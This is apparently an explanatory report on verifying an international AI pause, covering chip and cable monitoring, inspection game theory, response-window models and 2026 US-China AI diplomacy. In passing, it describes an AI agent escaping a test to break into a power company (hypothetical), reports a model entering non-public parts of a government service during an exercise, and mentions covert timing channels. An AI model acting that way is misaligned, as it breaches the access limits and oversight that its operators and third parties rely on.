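Inspectors could also monitor the data that enters and leaves a building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which devices on every outgoing cable compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Inspectors can later pick a fingerprint and demand the data behind it, which goes to a secure facility for checking. The operator cannot substitute innocent data because the fingerprint would not match. The design also removes any messages hidden in the timing of the traffic.

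This is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving through the cables. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying a disk out, and the operator could still use the new model inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

In principle, the most precise method is for chips to record the jobs they run. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could sign a certificate for every job. Inspectors would then have little need to infer what the chips were doing from electrical currents or cabling.

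This method is also among the least ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using the protected areas of AI chips for such certificates still requires research and development. Baker and colleagues note that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the comparable security features of Intel and AMD processors. Engineers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

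Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that on-chip controls able to resist a hostile state would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, their draft relies on inspectors inside the buildings that house the chips. If the inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, because it is much easier to check that a chip is off than to check what it is doing.

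### Research that needs few chips

Sensors in data centres will not detect a small team that develops a better training method on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, but about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences, and any of them might have a useful idea. Inspectors could interview researchers, track their jobs, and check the medium-sized training runs that the draft permits for signs of forbidden work, such as unfamiliar techniques in the code or models that keep improving while their training compute stays the same.

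Whistleblowers can help with every part of the inspectors' task, and governments could set up programmes for them almost immediately. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. With 500 people, the chance of at least one report within a year is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. The chance falls to 63% with 100 people and to less than 10% with 10 people. Whistleblowers are therefore much more useful for detecting a large hidden data centre than a small research team.

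MIRI's draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their relatives. If that cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 500 people would report a violation would drop to 39%. Interviews have a similar weakness, because a few well-prepared people can keep a story consistent. The draft also lets a researcher's own government supervise the interview, which protects the researcher from harassment but may frighten anyone with something to reveal.

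### How well the checks combine

Several imperfect checks of the same claim can work well together. Suppose sales records, satellite images and whistleblowers each have an independent 50% chance of exposing a hidden cluster. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 87.5%. Baker and colleagues believe governments could eventually have six largely independent kinds of check: features inside the chips, devices on the cables, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Six fully independent checks that each worked half the time would catch more than 98% of violations.

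These figures are correct only if the checks fail independently, which a capable cheat will try to prevent. Suppose half of all secret clusters are poorly hidden and half are well hidden, and each check exposes 90% of the poorly hidden ones and 10% of the well-hidden ones. Each check still catches half of the clusters overall, but three checks together catch 99.9% of the poorly hidden ones and only 27% of the well-hidden ones, an average of about 64%. A government that understands this will hide its cluster well. In the earlier example of a secret racer, inspectors had to catch more than one cheat in three to deter cheating, so 27% would be too low.

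One decision can defeat several checks at once. If a government builds its cluster on a military base, it can buy smuggled chips, generate its own electricity and employ only people it trusts, so sales records, utility data and whistleblowers would probably all fail to reveal it. Technical checks can also share a weakness, for example if the sensors and the inspectors' computers contain chips from the same compromised factory. And if either superpower can veto an inspection, additional good leads may add nothing to the first.

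### Protecting secrets

Inspectors who can see everything in a data centre can also steal information from it, so Baker and colleagues propose a shared computing room. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, while the host would guard the doors, block radio signals and control what leaves. The operator would bring its data into the room, and only the results of agreed tests would come out. A result of "pass" or "fail" carries one bit. A thousand such tests would release 125 bytes, while a model with a trillion weights takes up roughly a terabyte, so nobody could smuggle the model out through the results.

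Parts of this approach already exist. In a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute used protected areas on chips to test a model confidentially. But those organisations were co-operating, and the chips did not have to withstand attack by a hostile government. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI that both sides trusted could inspect the data and report only its verdict.

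Armed forces will probably resist even these arrangements. MIRI's draft lets sensitive sites have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks, but intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. An exempt data centre would be an obvious place for a forbidden training run, and one with 5,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in six days.

A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets for governments that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Baker and colleagues reply that America and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based despite the same danger. Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more cautious about comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Governments put up with costly nuclear inspections because they took the threat very seriously, and AI security has so far been a lower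 priority.

### Better algorithms, scattered chips and finished models

A fixed compute cap would go out of date even with excellent inspectors. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, the smallest cluster inspectors have to find shrinks at the same rate. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that cluster would shrink from 80 H100s to 27 after one year and 3 after three years. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, it would shrink from 80,000 H100s to below 10,000, roughly the smallest cluster satellites can reliably spot, in just under two years. Learning to find clusters a tenth of that size would give inspectors only about two more years.

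Past progress came from thousands of researchers who could work freely, so a ban on research would probably slow the trend. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before the other parts of a treaty do. Inspectors can keep tracking new chips and watching declared ones as the threshold falls, although doing so costs more.

Chips in different places can also train a model together. MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored as long as nobody links the groups. A hundred such groups contain 1,600 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they worked as well as a single cluster, or in about six months at a tenth of that efficiency. Each group would look legal by itself, so inspectors would have to detect the connection between them. The draft would ban research on better ways to train models across separate sites, but people would still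 know the existing methods.

The use of finished models may be the hardest thing to verify. A cap on training leaves companies free to run enormous numbers of chips for their customers, and those chips could also run AI agents that design better algorithms. A sensor would probably show the same kind of activity for both uses.

To tell whether people are using AI models for AI research, inspectors would need to know what they ask the models to do. AI companies already scan requests for signs of biological weapons work, but an international body that searched every conversation for AI research would also read much private and commercial material. Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse to help anyone break the treaty. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems, given a few years of work, although users of an open-weight model could remove the refusal. Training much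 more capable systems to refuse might be as hard as alignment, the problem that MIRI's treaty is supposed to give researchers time to solve.

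## How long would an agreement hold?

An agreement can hold even if inspectors miss some violations, as long as they catch enough of them early enough that a state would expect to lose by cheating. Suppose inspectors detect a violation in time with probability p, and the state loses L if they do and gains G if they don't. Its average gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative when p > G/(G + L). If G is 3 and L is 1, inspectors must detect more than 75% of violations in time to deter them.

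The secret racer in the earlier example stood to gain 1 if undetected and lose 2 if caught, so deterring it required at least a one-in-three chance of detection. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control and adds the effect of false alarms. Suppose that, without false alarms, deterrence requires a 75% chance of detection. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state one time in five, and each accusation reduces the state's payoff by 0.5, honesty becomes less attractive and the required chance rises to 77.5%. Inspectors may also become less vigilant when they believe a state is honest, since checking it would produce only false alarms, and the state can then start to cheat. Avenhaus finds that inspectors can avoid this by announcing in advance how sensitive their alarms will be and committing to that level. This is a reason to write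 the inspection rules into the treaty instead of letting governments argue over each inspection.

A heavier penalty also lowers the required probability. Raising L from 1 to 3 would reduce it from 75% to 50%. But no court can fine a superpower, so the main penalty for breaking an AI agreement would be the other side resuming its own work. That hurts the violator only if the other side finds out soon enough. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay that still meets an agreement's objectives. For AI, the time available may shrink even while both sides comply.

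### Why the response window shrinks

Gan, an economist, models two countries that pause AI capabilities work for 36 months but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. The pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and at full speed the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. Four times the compute makes research only twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year.

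The follower can advance through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion slows as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn. In a simplified version of the model, suppose the leader stops when it is 30 points ahead, and the follower gains 1 point a month from its own research plus 13% of the remaining gap. The follower catches up in about 12 months, compared with about six if it kept its initial pace of 4.9 points a month. The catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. Here that is ln(4.9)/0.13.

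A leader could therefore stop alone for about a year before the follower overtook it. A joint pause can last longer because both sides stop. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% with a joint pause of 12 months and 7% with one of 24 months. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. If it does not, a 24-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%.

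While both countries comply, their AI stays the same but their research capacity grows. A follower that secretly resumes work later in the pause will therefore catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two years. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work. Gan measures the window from the start of the breakout, so it includes the time needed to detect the violation. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation are fast enough at the start of the pause, but too slow for a breakout that starts in month 12. Gan's equations imply that the window would shrink to about one month by the end of a five-year pause like Plan A's.

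### What deterrence costs

Monitoring costs money, and Gan asks when both countries would willingly pay for enough of it. In the example, each country values joint restraint at 2.5, an unanswered breakout at 3.2, an open race at 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances at 0.6. A country that catches the other cheating will restart its own programme, because it values racing above waiting. Compared with joint restraint, the cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time. By the condition above, deterrence requires the probability of catching it in time to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

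In Gan's model, monitoring detects a breakout at random, at a rate that rises with spending. With a 12-month response window, a 32% chance of detection in time requires a rate of one detection every 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the required rate and its cost. Each country gains 1.5 from joint restraint compared with a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. Gan calls cooperation supportable as long as each side's gain covers the cost of deterring a breakout. With Gan's numbers, this requires a response window of at least 6.89 months, the "critical window". The actual window falls below that after month 18.9, although the follower is still as far behind as on the first day.

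The table shows how the date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
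| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

If the cost of monitoring doubles, cooperation fails from the start, because it would require the follower's catch-up time to be at least 13.79 months, and it is never that long. If the cost halves, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the leader's scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. In a longer pause, the same halved cost would sustain cooperation for about three years, well short of five.

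Equal safety research helps the agreement last longer by making continued restraint safer. In the example, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

A state that plans to cheat has a reason to comply at first, because the chance of catching a breakout in time would fall from 32% to about 17% by month 24 if the countries kept monitoring at its initial level. They could plan for this by tightening inspections each year or scheduling an earlier restart.

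Deterrence also offers limited protection if somebody attempts a breakout anyway. At the 32% threshold, 68% of attempts still succeed. A government worried about a reckless rival might want to hold the success rate to 10%. Even with the full 12-month window, this would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

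### Why close rivals have less time

A follower that relies on diffusion slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with plenty of chips does not. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader and learned nothing from it, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for at the original cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

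When countries have equally capable AI, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead. The response window then depends on how large a lead is decisive. Gan finds that if six months of full-speed progress is enough, cooperation can never be sustained. If it takes 12 months of progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

Finke puts America's lead over China at around seven months. In Gan's model, without diffusion, the leader needs to be at least 4.9 months ahead if the follower has a quarter of its compute, 7.3 months if the follower has half and 11.6 months if it has the same amount. America's lead would be long enough in the first case and slightly too short in the second. Chips are therefore an awkward thing to offer China for joining an agreement, because the extra compute would reduce the time America has to respond to a breakout.

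*The IAEA Solution* examines a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, depending partly on how far behind the laggard is. It would suit an AI agreement better if the leader shared discoveries in fields such as medicine, where they would not help the laggard build more capable AI.

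A large American advantage has a drawback too. In Gan's main example, each country expects to win half of the control over the world that a race would decide. If the leader expected 55%, the follower would value cooperation less and find a breakout more tempting, so cooperation would end in month 10.8. At 60%, it would end in month 2.9. Export controls can therefore give America more time to respond but also weaken China's reason to comply. The model does not link the two effects, so it cannot show which is larger.

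### How far to trust the dates

Gan's numbers describe a scenario that relies on three judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*: full-speed development takes 18 months, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The model implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured this. Some of the inputs have little effect on the result. If full-speed development took 36 months instead of 18, cooperation would last until month 19.1 instead of 18.9.

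The dates are much more sensitive to the dangers governments perceive. The main example assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe under cooperation and 40% in a race, although the simulation gives 2.3% and 80%. With the simulated risks, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would at first rather wait than respond to a breakout. Its threat to restart development would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation could be sustained only from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk, the countries would gain so little from restraint that cooperation would end almost at once. Greater fear of AI can therefore make an agreement more valuable but harder to enforce.

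Gan has no evidence for how much governments value survival or strategic control, so the national payoffs are assumptions too. Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. Yet in the simulation, a leader that waits out all 36 months and then restarts still finishes first, in month 39.6. If finishing first is what matters, the follower's breakout would not be decisive and the main example would greatly exaggerate the danger. The general finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, because it holds in every variation Gan tries that has a window.

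The model has only two countries. A third country outside the agreement could openly keep advancing, and both members might then have to restart development, even if neither had cheated and however closely they monitored each other.

The monitoring costs also leave out the secrets that inspectors learn, a security cost that Coe and Vaynman consider central. If exposing those secrets hurt a government as much as paying for the inspections, the total cost would double and the agreement could never begin. The problem would get worse with time, since a shorter window calls for more monitoring. But Gan considers one round of decisions at a time. Governments that expected to renew the agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by breaking it, which could make it last longer.

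### Would a cap on chip production help?

Limiting new chips is the most direct way negotiators could slow the window's shrinking. If both countries' compute stopped growing when the pause began, Gan's fitted values would put the follower's catch-up time at about 15 months throughout the pause. That is more than twice the critical window, so the agreement would have no closing date in the model. The draft by Scher and colleagues has an advantage here because its council could cap chip production.

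The cap would have to limit total computing power instead of the number of chips, because newer chips are faster. It might eventually have to cover ordinary computers too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer chips were on course to reach about twice its current level, the options under Plan A would be tradable production permits or a redesign that prevents people from training AI on the chips.

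Better algorithms would still shorten the window. If they kept improving at their past rate during the pause, the effect would be the same as tripling everyone's compute each year, compared with the fourfold growth in Gan's example. The window would close at about month 25, only about six months later than the original 18.9. A production cap therefore needs to be combined with limits on research, or at least better protection of the leader's ideas. In Gan's model, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3. But secrecy makes it harder for each side to see what the other is working on, which is why Plan A would have companies publish their algorithms.

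Although larger chip stocks are a danger, they also let the honest side respond if the other defects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges agreements by how much a state improves its chance of winning the race by defecting first. By this test, an agreement based on verification is probably more stable than it looks, because a state that defected suddenly would struggle to build a large lead. This depends on the other side noticing quickly, so the argument is weakest for the secret breakouts in Gan's model.

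### Do other models of AI races agree?

Gan fixes the payoffs so that each country would cheat if nobody were watching. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), whether each side would cheat depends on the danger. Their model concerns two profit-seeking firms, though they think it may also apply to America and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible, which would end both firms' profits.

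In one version of the model, the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. With the paper's sample values, where safety research moves at half of AI's top speed, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace if this rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and a safe pace are stable, as in the stag hunt. Above 1, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would rather slow down even if its rival kept racing.

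Delay in discovering a rival's progress matters most in the middle range, where a safe pace survives only if the delay is short enough, much as Gan's agreement requires a long enough response window. The formula gives a maximum delay of 0.27 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.75 and 0.61 units at a rate of 0.9. At rates above 1, a safe pace survives any delay. Convincing governments that the danger is real could therefore partly replace inspections. But in Gan's high-risk case, a state that still believes it can profit from a breakout may count on its frightened rival not to respond.

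*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing until disaster can become stable, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time. When each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, faster news can at first prevent both from stopping immediately, because each loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Still faster news restores the immediate stop. A treaty can reduce the temptation to wait by setting one date on which both sides stop.

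The information that inspectors collect can also be dangerous if an agreement collapses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that can each give up some performance to make a new technology safer. The race is "decisive" if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In a highly decisive race between hostile states, the second effect can outweigh the first, in which case public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk.

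In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is the gap in capability divided by the hostility between the states, up to a maximum of 100%. If hostility is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.3 gives a one-in-three chance of avoiding disaster, and a gap of 0.9 gives a 100% chance. When the states are equally capable, neither spends anything on safety. Close rivals therefore do worse in both models, because they have less time to respond to a breakout and would race more recklessly if the agreement failed.

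Secrecy also carries risks. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the American air force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time America learned the truth in 1961, it had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that in less decisive races, disaster is less likely when information is public than when it is secret.

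Races tend to become more decisive as the path to a technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb required. America spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible leaves more room for a pause. Governments that wait to negotiate until they are sure how to build superintelligence may have the strongest evidence of the danger, but they will also be more tempted to race.

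## Will governments agree? Gradual diplomacy and its record so far

Gradualists would start talks on issues small enough to settle quickly, while the route to superintelligence is still unclear. They want a hotline for AI emergencies, prompt warnings about serious incidents, shared ways of testing models, and bans on a few uses that governments have little interest in. Once officials from rival governments had learned to work together on these, they could try to agree on limits to AI development.

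Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) defines them as voluntary, non-binding measures that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. They can help prevent a war that neither side intends, but they don't require either side to give up its weapons or AI projects.

### Hotlines and rules at sea

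During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, using teleprinters. It was useful during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid and were not joining the war.

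American and Soviet warships had meanwhile been shadowing each other at close quarters, and sometimes they collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 did not require either navy to give up ships, but it barred crews from rehearsing attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. The two navies also agreed on signals, warned each other of dangerous exercises and met every year to review incidents.

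An AI hotline would help when a government cannot tell an accident from an attack. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company. Nine in ten such break-ins are accidents, such as an agent escaping from a test in California, and one in ten is a deliberate attack. Washington reports 80% of accidents over the hotline and falsely reports 20% of attacks as accidents. If Beijing receives a report, the chance that it is under attack falls from 10% to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.72), or about 3%. If no report arrives, the chance rises to about 31%.

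With a hotline, an accident that nobody reports looks more suspicious than it would without one. Accidents could easily go unreported, because a company may not notice that its agent has escaped, or may tell its government too late. The reports also become worthless if a government lies as often as it tells the truth. Each government therefore needs a quick way to learn about incidents from its own companies, and a reputation for honesty that it wants to keep.

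Shared testing methods would help each side judge the other's warnings. If American evaluators say that a model can help make a biological weapon, Chinese evaluators can take the claim more seriously if they know how the test works. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

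### Would small steps slow anyone down?

Treaty advocates object that measures such as dialogues and hotlines do not restrain anyone's AI development. Lonergan agrees that they would not hold back AI innovation or change the balance of AI power, and that they include no verification or enforcement. She therefore does not count them as arms control.

They also take time. Nine years passed between the hotline and SALT I, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal more than doubled in between. If AI diplomacy took as long while the compute needed for a given ability kept falling to a third each year, that compute would drop by a factor of 3^9, or nearly 20,000. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take about 5 × 10^21, which is below the level at which monitoring of training would start under MIRI's draft treaty.

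Gradualists can answer that governments will not sign a cap now, so small steps should be compared with no agreement. Small steps can also matter a good deal if the game is a stag hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, raising a government's confidence in its rival's restraint from 45% to 55% changes its better choice from racing to holding back. But a government would learn little from an accident hotline about whether its rival is training a dangerous model. It would learn more from exchanges of test results or notice of large training runs.

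Officials can also reuse the channels that early agreements create. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that would notify each other of missile launches. Officials later used the same offices to send the data that the INF and START treaties required. Governments could one day use a staffed AI channel to exchange chip inventories.

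Thomas Schelling argued more generally that rivals who cannot trust each other with one large bargain may manage a series of small ones. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, mutual racing 2, and racing alone 5. If the two sides split this bargain into ten steps, each worth a tenth as much, a state that cheats at the first step gains 0.1. But if its rival then stops cooperating, the state loses 0.2 at each of the nine remaining steps, or 1.8 in all.

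A state gains by cheating at the last step, when there is no future cooperation left to lose. A state that expects this has a reason to cheat one step earlier, and so on back to the first step. The bargain survives if nobody knows which step will be the last. With these numbers, honesty is the better choice as long as there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another step. This reasoning suits a yearly exchange of test results, where a cheat gains little, but not a breakout, because a state that gained a decisive lead in a single step would not care about the remaining ones.

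The Cold War record doesn't show whether small steps lead to large ones. American and Soviet officials signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and their leaders signed SALT I there the next day. The naval talks are very unlikely to have caused SALT I. Both agreements probably came about because the two governments wanted better relations.

A hotline also fails if one side doesn't answer. China suspended several military dialogues with America in 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Americans want communication most when relations are bad, but China has tended to treat it as a reward for good relations. An AI channel that closed during a crisis over Taiwan would be unavailable when misreading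 a cyberattack was most dangerous.

### From nuclear launches to an incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account quoted by Lonergan. The understanding is not a treaty and nobody can inspect compliance, but both governments publicly affirmed it.

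It covers only the decision to launch. A general could keep the final say over that and still rely on AI to detect incoming missiles. Lonergan points out that AI creates new risks as it enters the military decision-making of two nuclear powers, even if neither lets AI decide whether to launch. China had raised a similar worry in a 2021 position paper, which listed strategic miscalculation and escalation among the dangers of military AI.

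The subject came up again under President Trump, at the Beijing summit in May 2026. According to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When reporters asked which ones, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The leaders signed nothing on AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

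Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more results. The weekend before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls that month's talks the countries' first AI dialogue, but they were only the first of Trump's presidency.

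Both governments then published what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. They match on substance, with both saying that the countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November 2026".

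Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". If the two governments did not settle on one term for a dialogue, they will need to take more care with the definitions in a binding agreement.

Neither text explains how the channel would work. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

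A recent case shows why the criteria matter. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is not part of the channel. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry instead, US officials might have thought the incident too minor to report, while Chinese officials might have taken it for espionage.

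CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts still thought the working groups were valuable after the September summit because they could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That may help the AI channel, since an officer who receives a strange alert about a cyberattack will want to talk to an officer in the other country's military.

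### Bessent's plans

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Each government would also be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents.

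These are close to the measures gradualists recommend and to the first stages of the route MIRI's researchers proposed towards their treaty. But Bessent was describing what America expected, and EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list testing or human judgment among the topics. Bessent also said that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", and the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

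### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and days after America tightened its chip controls. They published no joint text on AI. Their agreement is known only from separate descriptions, which differ considerably.

Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, nobody can say whether either country is complying.

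The next day Bessent was more specific. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called it very important that the leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

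Those versions would forbid different things. Suppose a commander approves a bombing campaign and an AI then chooses 1,000 targets without further review. This would satisfy the last version, because a human was involved in launching the operation, but it would break the rule that humans take part in *any* military decision. Bessent did not say which version the leaders had in mind, or whether a person who simply clicks "approve" counts as being involved.

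The Chinese account mentions neither guardrails nor a military pledge. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could in principle cover AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry said Trump had called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it described no specific mechanism.

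Bessent may still be right despite China's silence, since governments often leave things out of summaries and a promise to keep humans involved in military action would fit what Xi has said in public. But an American who later accused China of breaking the pledge would have no Chinese text to cite. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is narrower, but it is much stronger evidence of what China has accepted.

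If the military pledge is real, it still goes further than either country had gone before. In February 2026, both declined to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 other governments endorsed at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. Like the other limits on use that Vaynman and Volpe prefer for technologies of this kind, the pledge would need no inspectors in data centres. But it would be very hard to check, because a drone looks the same from the ground whether a person or a program chose its target.

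On the same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that America opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, although he accepted that its harmful side needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his stance with Xi's. Trump's positions are compatible if he means that the two leading powers may agree on a few precautions between themselves but that no international body should set rules for American companies. He had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent similarly calls that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

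At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes, but their declaration contained no new arms control agreement. China had suspended its nuclear talks with America in 2024, so even a dialogue would be a change.

### Did the November round take place?

Whether the two governments kept their September promise of another "exchange" depends on whether the leaders' own meeting counts. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggests that the promise referred to that meeting, and Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, but they also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran within an hour, which left little time for testing methods. Neither Xinhua's report of the meeting nor Bessent's account mentions a working session of experts, and as of 17 November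 neither government had announced a date for a separate session. The governments may have kept their promise in form, but there is no public sign that technical talks took place.

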